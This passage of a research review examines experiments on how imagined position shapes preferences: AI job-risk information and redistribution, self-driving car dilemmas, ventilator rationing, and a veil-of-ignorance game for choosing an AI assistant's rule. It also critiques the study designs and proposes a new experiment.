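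Workers supported redistribution more when the figure they saw was higher than they had estimated. Golin and Rauh combined preferences on taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income into one index, which rose by 0.22 standard deviations for every 100 percentage points by which the figure exceeded the worker's own estimate. Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their estimate scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than comparable workers who saw no figure. They wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher and a basic income about twice as large. When the gap was under 50 points, the figure raised the index by 0.12 standard deviations.

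Good news had no systematic effect on the index, although very good news reduced support for spending on retraining and help for the poor. Cruces and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Buenos Aires, where only people who had placed themselves too high changed their views.

The effect of the information is much smaller than the link between fear and preferences in an ordinary survey. Among workers with similar jobs and backgrounds, those who were certain of losing their job scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the index than those who saw no risk, about four times the effect of a 100-point surprise. Most of the link may come from something else, such as a pessimistic temperament that makes people both fearful and keen on redistribution. But workers may also have believed only part of what they read. If they moved their own estimate a quarter of the way towards the figure they were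 given, a true effect of 0.87 would show up as 0.22. Golin and Rauh asked workers for their estimates only before giving them the information, so the data fit both explanations.

The figures reported other workers' fears, not forecasts, so the experiment does not show that anyone was wrong about the place they expected to have. The figures also described a whole occupation, so a nurse who learns that other nurses feel threatened may want more redistribution for her colleagues' sake as well as her own.

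Fears have probably grown since then. Hartley and colleagues' average of 20 percent covered only two years, and at a constant rate it would be 67 percent over ten. The questions differ, and people may not expect a constant rate, but a figure that alarmed a worker in early 2022 might reassure the same worker now.

Other researchers have also told workers about their own occupation, with mixed results. According to *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), Lergetporer and colleagues found that workers underestimated how much of their occupation machines could do and changed their training plans when they found out. Golin and Rauh saw no change in plans to retrain or switch occupation, but very bad news made workers 9 points more likely to say they would join a union. In a 2025 experiment described in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), Anelli and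 colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

People who are told that AI can do much of their work also don't necessarily expect to lose out. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that workers in Western Europe whose occupations are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and job prospects from it, and tend to support redistribution less. An experiment that only tells people how exposed they are may therefore raise some people's imagined position and lower other people's.

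### News about other people's jobs

Most experiments on the subject describe what AI or automation does to workers in general. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave 2,977 Americans a newspaper-style story about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workforce. In one version, machines would replace the workers, while the control version gave no cause for the layoffs.

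Readers of the automation story were slightly more negative about technology's effect on American jobs, by 0.08 standard deviations, but not about its effect on their own jobs. Their support for aid to displaced workers, taxes and rules for firms, tariffs and immigration limits did not change detectably, although the experiment could have detected an effect of 0.13 standard deviations. They were also 4 points more likely to say that firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost. Because both groups had read about layoffs, the comparison shows whether it matters to people that machines are the cause, but provides little evidence about how they react to the threat of losing a job.

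The cause did seem to matter to people who said that a robot had once taken their job. In the control group, they favoured restricting immigration more than other respondents did, by 0.42 standard deviations. The difference was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among those who read that machines were the cause. Ladreit concludes that some displaced workers blame foreigners for jobs they lost to automation. So people can know that their position has worsened and still want a policy that does not address the cause.

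In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults in March 2024 that AI able to replace people in a wide range of professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to technology, but hardly changed their views on when this would happen or what the government should do. When each forecast was considered separately, only the 2060 one raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more believable than the nearer dates.

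Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read only about the jobs and wages that workers would lose when a firm brought in new technology. Others read about both gains and losses, either in general terms or with figures. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read only about the losses rated the fairness of the firm's decision at 3.23 on average, compared with 3.68 for those who read about gains and losses in general terms and 3.37 for those who saw figures. Support for eight policies, from basic income to trade restrictions, was the same in all three groups.

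The figures varied at random, so Magistro and colleagues could also compare their effects. The price of the firm's product had the largest effect. The fairness rating was 3.52 when the price fell by half and 3.19 when it did not change. They suggest this is because everyone buys things, whereas few readers work in the kind of factory described. If so, readers did picture themselves in the story, but as customers rather than workers. The experiment did not ask them about their own prospects, so this remains a guess.

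Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements did not significantly change people's estimates of their own risk of losing their job. A couple of months later, 2,991 of the respondents answered again, and the differences in policy preferences had disappeared.

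### Trying the technology

People could learn more about their own prospects from using AI than from reading about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. All had ChatGPT accounts, but most rarely or never used them. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT for the tasks and told the rest not to.

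On average, those who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their job. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat or want the government to limit it. But they were more in favour of government training programmes and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that these people expected to gain from AI themselves and wanted the government to help those who would not.

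This explanation was not among the preregistered predictions, and some of the details fit self-interest better. Among women, 13 percent of the control group feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills, compared with 7 percent of those who used ChatGPT. The women who used it also supported unemployment benefits less, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among men, the fear was slightly more common with ChatGPT (10 percent against 8), and support for benefits was about 0.3 points higher. People without a degree became more afraid of being outcompeted, and their views on social policy shifted more than those of graduates. The subgroups are small, and a 2-percentage-point rise in fear among men can hardly explain much. But some people's imagined position may have changed even though the average level of fear did not.

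| Experiment | Beliefs about oneself | Beliefs about society | Policy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollman: sham forecast of own rank | expected rank not measured | AI more often "a force for good" after good news than after bad | no detectable change in ideology |
| Golin and Rauh: risk in own occupation | new estimate not measured | inequality more often seen as a problem after very bad news | more redistribution after bad news |
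| Ladreit: automation as cause of layoffs | no change | slightly worse outlook for American jobs | no change |
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced: date of AI's arrival | little change | little change | no change |
| Magistro and colleagues: costs and benefits | not measured | firm's decision seems fairer when benefits are included | no change |
| Battiston and colleagues: politicians' statements | no change in own job risk | more or less concern about job losses, depending on the statement | demand for intervention changes, then returns to normal |
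| Haslberger and colleagues: using ChatGPT | same job risk on average, more expected benefit | more favourable view of AI | more support for training |

### Why the results differ

Most of these experiments could not have shown whether an imagined position affects policy preferences, because they did not clearly change anyone's imagined position. Ladreit's readers and Battiston and colleagues' respondents learned about the labour market but did not change how they saw their own jobs. Golin and Rauh gave people a number about their own occupation, and theirs was the experiment that found a clear effect on support for redistribution. That is the best evidence here that expected position matters, though the effect is modest even when the news is very bad.

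However, telling people about their own jobs doesn't always change the policies they want. Haslberger and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Zhang in which information about automation, some of it specific to the respondent's job, changed beliefs about the risk but not policy preferences. Because beliefs did change, disbelief can't fully explain that result, though it probably accounts for part of Dollman's null result and for the weak response to a forecast that AI would arrive in 2026.

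Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific findings about automation, the policies people wanted shifted in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. A gloomy story, likewise, tells nothing new to people who already expect the worst. Researchers who don't measure expectations in advance may therefore conclude that there was no effect when two opposite effects cancelled out.

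The results also depend on which policies a study asks about. In Ladreit's control group, close to three-quarters already supported retraining and financial help for displaced workers, which left little room for an increase. People who feel threatened may also want something other than redistribution. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites earlier findings that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily training, and that citizens may also want to slow technological change or regulate AI. The videos of AI doing people's own tasks affected support for this kind of restriction, which Dollman's questions about capitalism and the rich did not cover.

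Self-interest may also play only a small part in political opinions. Dollman points out that even winning the lottery or receiving a basic income has had inconsistent effects on economic ideology, so reading a few sentences about a possible change in status is unlikely to shift it. Dollman nonetheless finds it very implausible that such news has no effect at all. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, doubt that experiments in which people imagine losing their job to AI tell us much about elections. They mention Andrew Yang, whose 2020 American presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment and failed to win over many voters. But voters may ignore a candidate for many reasons, and none of the experiments above gives a good estimate of how much weight people put on their own position. Researchers would need to know what position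 each respondent had in mind to estimate that.

### A design that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would describe one AI future in full, perhaps that of the five-group country, and randomly assign people a place in it. Every respondent would see the same table of incomes under fast and shared deployment and the same account of work, public services and ownership, then choose between the two policies. Five conditions would each put respondents in a different group, from lowest to highest. A sixth would put them behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of landing in each group, and a seventh would leave their place unspecified, as ordinary polls do.

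Perhaps a week earlier, respondents would estimate their percentage chance of ending up in each fifth of the income distribution in an economy where AI does much of the work. They would also answer questions about redistribution, so the researcher could account for their existing ideology. Retired people could take part if the description covered pensions and savings as well as wages.

The researcher openly tells participants what place they will have in an imagined society, so nobody has to believe a fake algorithm. This also removes placement error, since everyone in a given condition knows where they will be. If people in the lowest and top groups then chose differently, that would show the effect of position itself.

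The earlier worked example can also be used to estimate own-position weight. If people care only about their own income and the national mean, those in the lowest group choose sharing when they give their own income more than one-third of the weight, and those in the middle group when they give it more than two-thirds. Suppose 70 percent of the lowest group and 40 percent of the middle group choose sharing. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so about 40 percent of people give their own income more than two-thirds of the weight, and another 30 percent give it between one-third and two-thirds. The choices of the fourth and top groups test the assumption that people care only about their own income and the mean. Fast deployment raises both for these groups, so if many of their members choose sharing, people must also care about something else, such as the worst off,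 and the estimate needs a richer model.

The condition that leaves people's place open resembles an ordinary poll. If respondents in it who expected to be near the top answered like those assigned to the top, and those who expected to be near the bottom answered like those assigned to the bottom, ordinary polls would be measuring imagined positions. Comparing the overall result with the choice behind the veil would show how much those positions shift it. The comparison would be imperfect because some people behind a veil choose sharing to avoid risk.

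People might ignore the place assigned to them and answer from their real one. If the position they expected in the earlier survey still predicted their choices after they had all been told they were in the lowest group, they had not fully accepted the assignment. Small payments could make the assigned place more real. For example, respondents could receive a bonus proportional to their assigned group's income under the policy the majority chose. Even then, someone assigned to the lowest group would have to imagine life there, and could make the same perspective error as an outsider.

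Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each condition, or some 2,700 across all seven, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent support for sharing. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 percent, it would need almost 11,000 people in total, about as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

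## Passenger or pedestrian: experiments on self-driving cars and scarce medical care

People in a car crash have only a few possible positions, such as passenger or pedestrian, so researchers can easily ask respondents to imagine being in one of them. The best-known experiments that do this are by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. In six online surveys, they asked Americans about a self-driving car that cannot brake in time and must kill either the pedestrians ahead or its passenger.

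In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding in the car with a relative, and they still rated the morality of the sacrifice at about 60 on average on a 100-point scale.

They were much less keen to own such a car. When they rated how likely they were to buy each type, the median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms three times, once for morality, once for use in other people's cars and once for use in a car they would buy themselves. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people got medians of 50, 50 and 33. The drop from 50 to 33 for the same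 algorithm depends on whose car it is in.

Support for a legal mandate was low too. In the fifth survey, the median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70, but average agreement that the law should enforce it stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, and was about 40 when a car would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandate could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology, though they add that opinion on such a new issue may change.

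Own-position weight easily explains the preference for a protective car, since the buyer sits in it. It less easily explains the opposition to a mandate, because a mandate also covers the cars that might hit the respondent. A selfish person with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people in the crash should welcome the mandate, because it cuts their chance of dying from 10 in 11 to 1 in 11. Respondents may have pictured themselves only as passengers, as the scenarios told them to. They may also have disliked a law that orders someone's death, or distrusted the government to write it.

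### Giving people both positions

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested what happens when people picture themselves in both positions. In each of three experiments with 300 people, some read that they were the passenger, while others read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In the first two experiments, respondents divided £50,000 between a car that swerves and kills its passenger and a car that stays on course and kills the pedestrians. In the first, those told they were the passenger gave about £10,000 more to the car that stays on course, while those told they could be in either position gave about £30,000 more to the car that swerves. The second experiment gave similar results.

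Other respondents read the passenger-only story with a stranger in the car. Asked the same question, they said they would pay about £10,600 more for the car that swerves. Imagining oneself rather than a stranger as the passenger therefore changed this difference by more than £20,000 in the first experiment and by about £17,000 in the second. This is unusually direct evidence that an imagined position affects a stated preference. When the story mentioned both positions, it made little difference whether it was about the respondent or a stranger.

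Martin and colleagues conclude that mandates need not put buyers off, and they recommend that car makers present both perspectives in their safety information. However, it is doubtful that the answers predict what people would buy. Someone who buys a car will nearly always be inside it when it crashes, so the chance of being a pedestrian gives them a selfish reason to want other people's cars to swerve, but not their own. The respondents may have considered which cars should be on the road rather than which car they would buy.

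### Choosing before knowing who you are

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the veil of ignorance as an exercise to complete before making a moral judgement. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 people in total. In the self-driving car version, participants imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of nine pedestrians. They read that they would have a 9 in 10 chance of living if the law made the car swerve, and a 1 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on course. They then said what they would want from "a purely self-interested perspective". Finally, they considered the ordinary dilemma, without the odds, and judged whether it was acceptable to program the car to minimise deaths.

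People who had done the exercise were more likely to favour saving the greater number than people who had gone straight to the ordinary dilemma. They were also more likely to favour pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The same pattern appeared in a medical dilemma, which The Ladders describes as involving a hospital with limited oxygen, and in a real choice between donating to a more or less effective charity.

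The answer to the exercise follows almost automatically from the odds. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, the formula V = Σpᵢuᵢ gives 0.9 for swerving and 0.1 for staying on course, so even a completely selfish person should choose to swerve. This is how Harsanyi's veil is meant to work. Rawls's worst-off rule doesn't favour either option, because someone is certain to die either way. Such a dilemma therefore can't show which of the two principles people hold. The experiments do show that the exercise affects the judgement people make afterwards, when the odds no longer apply.

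Martin and colleagues object that the odds are not even, because a selfish person is safer if the car swerves. They prefer a 50 percent chance of being the passenger and a 50 percent chance of being a pedestrian. But that would give one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, whereas an impartial judge counts each person equally. Their own scenario doesn't state the odds, so some readers may have worked out that ten of the eleven people were pedestrians.

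The objection does raise the question of whether the exercise makes people less selfish or just draws their attention to the numbers. In one of the 2019 experiments, with 735 people, the control group did a similar exercise with the odds reversed, giving them a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. They had to think about the same probabilities and the same people, but afterwards they were less likely to favour minimising deaths than those given fair odds. Thinking about odds is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

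However, reversing the odds also reverses the selfish answer, so people who only wanted to be consistent with what they had just said would produce the same result. The reversed odds alone therefore don't rule out anchoring, the tendency of one answer to pull the next towards it, although Huang and colleagues say that their experiments as a whole do.

### Revealing the roles step by step

Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave people a third option, so that helping the worst off and saving the greatest number led to different choices. Their 239 Italian participants considered a self-driving car with one passenger and three pedestrians in front of it. The car could make one of three manoeuvres, each of which gave the four people different chances of survival, in percent:

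| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 50 |
| Save the most people | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 74.5 |
| Help the worst off | 42 | 38 | 38 | 90 | 52 |

Participants chose three times, with more information each time. At first they saw only the percentages, without knowing which belonged to the passenger. Next they learned who had which chance of survival, but not who they would be. Finally, half of them learned that they were the passenger and half that they were Pedestrian 1. The table shows the percentage who chose each manoeuvre:

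| Manoeuvre | Percentages only | Roles revealed | Own role: passenger | Own role: pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 4 | 6 | 28 | 5 |
| Save the most people | 64 | 52 | 28 | 72 |
| Help the worst off | 33 | 42 | 44 | 23 |

Revealing the roles made people less likely to save the most lives and more likely to help the worst off. Bruno and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the labels encouraged people to share the risk more evenly. The wording may also have contributed, because participants read that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians, which could be taken to mean a 50 percent chance of each. Anyone who read it that way would calculate a 50 percent chance of surviving if the most people were saved, barely above the 49 percent from helping the worst off. Without the labels, they could not have made this calculation.

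The effect of the labels is uncertain. In a follow-up with 76 people, who saw the scenarios in varying order, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and helping the worst off was the most popular choice with and without labels.

Learning one's own role had a much larger effect. Passengers and pedestrians differed by 45 percentage points in their support for saving the most people. The follow-up suggests that this gap was due to the danger people faced rather than their role. Everyone who learned their role in the follow-up was a pedestrian, but only about a quarter chose to save the most people when they themselves would almost certainly die as a result, compared with 64 percent when they would be saved.

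Even so, only 28 percent of the passengers chose the manoeuvre that was best for them. The weight passengers gave their own position can't explain all the other choices. Suppose a passenger gives weight w to their own chance of survival and 1 − w to the average for all four people. Protecting the passenger is best if w is above one-fifth, and saving the most people is best if it is below. Helping the worst off is never best, yet it was the passengers' most common choice. Many of them must have cared about something else, such as not leaving anybody with a 1 percent chance of survival.

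The choices made behind the veil are also evidence that it does not always lead people to save the greater number. The average was 52 percent for helping the worst off and 74.5 percent for saving the most people, a difference of almost one life per crash, although Bruno and colleagues describe the first option's expected value as just below the second's. A third of participants chose to help the worst off when they saw only the percentages, and about half did in the follow-up. Some may not have worked out the averages. Others may have put fairness above the number of survivors, as participants did in a Google DeepMind experiment on AI assistants that Dolan (2023) describes in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*.

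### One ventilator and two patients

The clearest test of whether a veil brings people with opposed interests closer to agreement comes from medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). Staff were preparing to connect a 65-year-old to it when a 25-year-old arrived. Whoever got the ventilator would live to 80, and the other would die. Participants read the case for "first come, first served" and the case for saving the most years of life, then judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

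One randomly chosen group first did a veil exercise in which they imagined having a 50 percent chance of being either patient. If the older patient got the ventilator, they had an even chance of being 65 and living another 15 years or being 25 and dying. If the younger patient got it, they had an even chance of being 65 and dying or being 25 and living another 55 years. Giving it to the younger patient would therefore give them 20 more years of life on average.

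In the first study, with 414 people, 53 percent of the control group accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 66 percent of those who had done the exercise. In a larger replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 53 and 61 percent. The replication included enough older people to compare age groups:

| Age | Acceptable, control group | Acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted it during the exercise |
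|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 33 percentage points without the exercise and disappeared with it. But only 37 people aged 60 or over remained in the veil group, so the true share of people that age who would accept giving the younger patient priority could plausibly be from 46 to 76 percent. Huang and colleagues had excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check, which removed half the older people in the veil group but only about a tenth of the older people in the control group. With everyone included, the gap still shrank from 32 points to 8, and the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

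The results suggest that the exercise both reduced self-interest and made people more inclined to save years of life. Support nearly doubled among older people but fell slightly among the young. If the exercise had only made people more inclined to save years of life, support should have risen among the young too, since it had plenty of room to rise. If it had only removed self-interest, the young and the old should have met near the middle-aged control group's 47 percent. They met at 62 percent, and the middle-aged rose to a similar level. This reasoning assumes that middle-aged people are roughly neutral, which may be wrong, since a 55-year-old has more reason to identify with the older patient.

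The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim that the veil eliminated self-serving bias. During the exercise, when everyone had the same even chance of being either patient, the young were still 21 points more likely than the old to want the younger patient saved. People may not have fully set aside their real age. The young and the old may also have valued the outcomes differently. A 70-year-old knows what life after 65 is like, while a 20-year-old has to guess and may think it worth less than it is. That would be a perspective error, which equal odds would not correct. Or perhaps neither group was mistaken, and they disagreed about how bad it is to die at 25.

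People sometimes favour the greater number even without a veil. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, an overwhelming majority chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than one. The respondents were not among those waiting for rescue, so they had no personal position to set aside. A veil should have the most effect when respondents have something to lose, as the older people did in the ventilator study.

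### Why a crash is easier to put behind a veil than an economy

In a crash dilemma, a researcher can calculate the odds of being in each position by counting the people involved. The exercise states these odds, so nobody can make a placement error. Almost everyone also agrees that living is better than dying, which leaves little room for disagreement about the value of the outcomes. In the ventilator study, each patient would also either live or die, but the patients had different numbers of years to lose. That small difference was enough to make young and old participants answer differently, even behind the veil.

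An economy reshaped by AI has far more positions than a car crash does, and each combines income with work, health, status and dependence on others. A researcher could give respondents an equal chance of landing in each group of the five-group country, but the groups' incomes would still be forecasts. Two people may disagree about fast deployment because one expects it to raise average income and the other doesn't, and hiding their own positions from them would not settle that disagreement. A deployment policy may also change how many people end up in each position, such as by moving much of the middle group into the lowest one, whereas a crash involves the same people whatever the car does.

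If the researcher leaves the odds out because nobody knows them, the choice depends more on temperament. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that Rawls's conclusion reflects pessimism and an aversion to risk and to ambiguity (unknown odds). Two perfectly impartial people who don't know where they will end up could therefore choose different AI policies because one is more cautious. Researchers would have to measure attitudes to risk and ambiguity separately before treating support for sharing as concern for the worst off.

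Respondents would also have to understand a much more complicated exercise. In the larger ventilator study, people in the veil group had to imagine an equal chance of being either of two patients, and 45 percent of them failed at least one comprehension check, compared with 13 percent of the control group. Part of the difference arose because the veil group had two checks to pass and the control group only one. By contrast, even the five-group country has ten outcomes to compare. If researchers excluded everyone who misunderstood the exercise, the remaining sample might no longer resemble the public whose preferences the study was meant to measure.

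## Choosing rules for an AI assistant without knowing one's place

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, avoided most of these difficulties by using four fields of trees in place of an economy. Participants chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help some of the people working the fields more than others. Some participants chose before knowing which field they would get. The researchers, most of whom worked for the AI company DeepMind, ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom.

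### The harvesting game

Participants read that they would harvest trees alongside three other people, each in a separate field. A random draw assigned the four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. Each person's bonus, up to £1.50, grew with the number of trees harvested from their field, including those the assistant collected. The researchers told each participant that their choice alone would set the assistant's rule and that the other three would never learn who had made it.

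Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. The prioritarian principle would have it collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged", while the maximisation principle would have it collect as many trees as possible, which meant working mainly in the dense fields. Bar charts showed how each principle would affect each field. The control group learned which field was theirs before choosing, and the veil group learned this afterwards.

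Everyone knew how the draw worked, and only a number of trees was at stake. That left little room for placement error or perspective error, so the game mainly tested own-position weight.

If people cared only about their expected bonus, the veil should have reduced support for the prioritarian principle. About half the control group would choose that principle, because it helps the sparser fields, and the other half would choose the maximisation principle. Behind the veil, participants have a one in four chance of being given each field, so everyone would choose the maximisation principle because it has the larger average harvest, as Harsanyi predicted. In four of the five studies, the veil instead increased support for the prioritarian principle.

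| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritarian principle | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | written description | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7–37.6 |
| 2 | same, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5–4.5 |
| 3 | playable game | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2–4.0 |
| 4 | participants know the others are bots | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4–16.8 |
| 5 | rules labelled only A and B | 196 | no significant effect | |

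The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't. If 75 of 100 people behind the veil choose the prioritarian principle, the odds are 3. If 50 of 100 people in the control group choose it, the odds are 1. The odds ratio is 3, although only one and a half times as many people choose the principle behind the veil. If half of the control group chose the principle, an odds ratio of 9.3 would mean 90 percent support behind the veil, and one of 2.2 would mean 69 percent. These conversions are only illustrations, because Weidinger and colleagues also adjusted for the fields that people in the control group had. A chart accompanying Gabriel and McKee's *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), a summary by two of the researchers, shows almost three-quarters of the veil group choosing the prioritarian principle.

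The estimate of 9.3 from study 1 is probably too high. Its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is very wide, and the two larger studies, whose plans the researchers registered in advance, found much smaller effects. The veil still made a difference in study 3, where participants moved a figure around a virtual field for a minute and learned the rules from videos of the assistant at work instead of from bar charts.

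Study 5 kept the charts but called the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five). This result does not match Gabriel and McKee's statement that the pattern emerged in all five versions of the game. With 196 people, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as those in studies 2 and 3. The wording may also matter. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to reason morally about a rule if nobody describes it to them in words. Another possible explanation is that people can tell from the phrase "most disadvantaged" which answer sounds kind. The control group in the earlier studies read the same phrase, but members with dense fields had to give up part of their bonus to act on it.

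### Choosing again with a new field

After the round, each participant got a new field at random and said which rule they would want if they played again. Weidinger and colleagues called it reflective endorsement when someone who had benefited from their rule the first time kept it even though they would lose from it in the new field. This tested Rawls's argument that people would still accept principles chosen behind the veil after it was lifted.

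In studies 1 to 3, people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their rule when it went against their own interest, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. In study 2, 66 percent of the veil group kept the prioritarian principle after moving to a dense field, compared with 30 percent of the control group. The veil made no such difference among people who had chosen the maximisation principle and then moved to a sparse field; 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the control group kept it. This counts against the idea that people behind the veil just wanted to be consistent with their first answer, because that would have led them to keep either rule.

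Part of the gap between 66 and 30 percent could arise even if the veil changed nobody's values. Suppose 30 of every 100 people always want to help the worst off and the other 70 want the largest bonus. In the control group, all 100 would choose the prioritarian principle if they had a sparse field, but only the 30 would keep it in a dense one. Behind the veil, the 30 would choose it, and perhaps 15 of the others would too, in case they drew a sparse field. In a dense field, the 15 would then drop it, so 67 percent of those who had chosen it would keep it, compared with 30 percent in the control group, which almost exactly matches the real figures.

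However, only 45 percent of people in this example choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, whereas most people in the experiments did. If the share in study 2 was close to three-quarters, about half of all participants behind the veil would have kept the principle in a dense field, compared with at most 30 percent of the control group. So the veil probably made some people more committed to helping the worst off. A cleaner test would compare everyone who moved from a sparse field to a dense one, regardless of what they chose first.

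Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference in reflective endorsement, but they may have been too small to detect one. In study 1, which was about the same size, only 27 people behind the veil had a selfish reason to switch. The second choice was also hypothetical in all five studies, so people could stand by their principle without losing any money.

### Fairness or fear of a bad draw

Someone who chooses the prioritarian principle behind the veil may think it is fair, or may be afraid of getting the sparsest field. If the chance of landing in the worst position were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 4, a cautious person would have less reason to choose the principle, but someone who believes that the worst off should come first would still choose it.

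Economists and political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied the veil to AI. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments in which groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland agreed on a rule for distributing income before they knew what each of them would get. They could maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one maximised the lowest income and ten maximised the average. About three-quarters chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, which had also been the clear favourite in the earlier *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987).

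Weidinger and colleagues offered no such compromise. Participants who wanted a large total harvest but did not want anyone to do very badly had to choose one of the two extremes. The majority who chose the prioritarian principle may therefore include many people who would have preferred a guaranteed minimum.

The students gave both charity and insurance as reasons for a guaranteed minimum. One said, "I don't want to see people starve to death". Another, whose earnings would depend on an unknown task, wanted some protection in case their skills turned out to be worthless. But caution does not seem to have determined how high the groups set the minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave some groups a $40 credit and described the possible outcomes as deductions from it, because they expected the prospect of a loss to make people more protective. In Manitoba, the average minimum was $10,167 a year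 in these groups and $10,357 in the others, although there were only 13 groups in total. Attitudes to risk were only weakly related to the level of the minimum. The students did not know their position in the experiment, but their general views on redistribution still accounted for 44 percent of the variation.

Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, had people choose between hypothetical societies for an imagined grandchild without knowing the grandchild's place in them. On average, people were fairly averse to inequality and cared a good deal about the grandchild's income relative to other people's. But people who rejected an unequal society may only have been protecting the grandchild from the risk of poverty.

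*Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) used both lotteries and imagined societies to separate the two motives, since a lottery involves risk but no unequal society to live in. People were quite cautious, with a median relative risk aversion between 2 and 3. On this scale, 0 means that only the average matters, and 1 corresponds to the logarithm of income in the earlier example. Someone at 2 would consider an even chance of 20 thousand or 160 thousand a year no better than a certain 35.6 thousand. Most people were also willing to pay something to live in a more equal society, so caution was not their only motive.

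Caution alone can lead someone to choose shared deployment, as the log version of the five-group country showed. Adding the third policy from that example, which pays every group 41 thousand, would show whether people put the worst off first. Rawls's worst-off rule ranks this policy highest, but a selfish person with a risk aversion of 2 and an equal chance of landing in each group ranks it last, because they value fast deployment as much as a guaranteed income of 41.4 thousand and shared deployment as much as one of 55.1 thousand. A choice between only two policies, or two rules for an assistant, cannot distinguish this person from someone who follows Rawls's rule.

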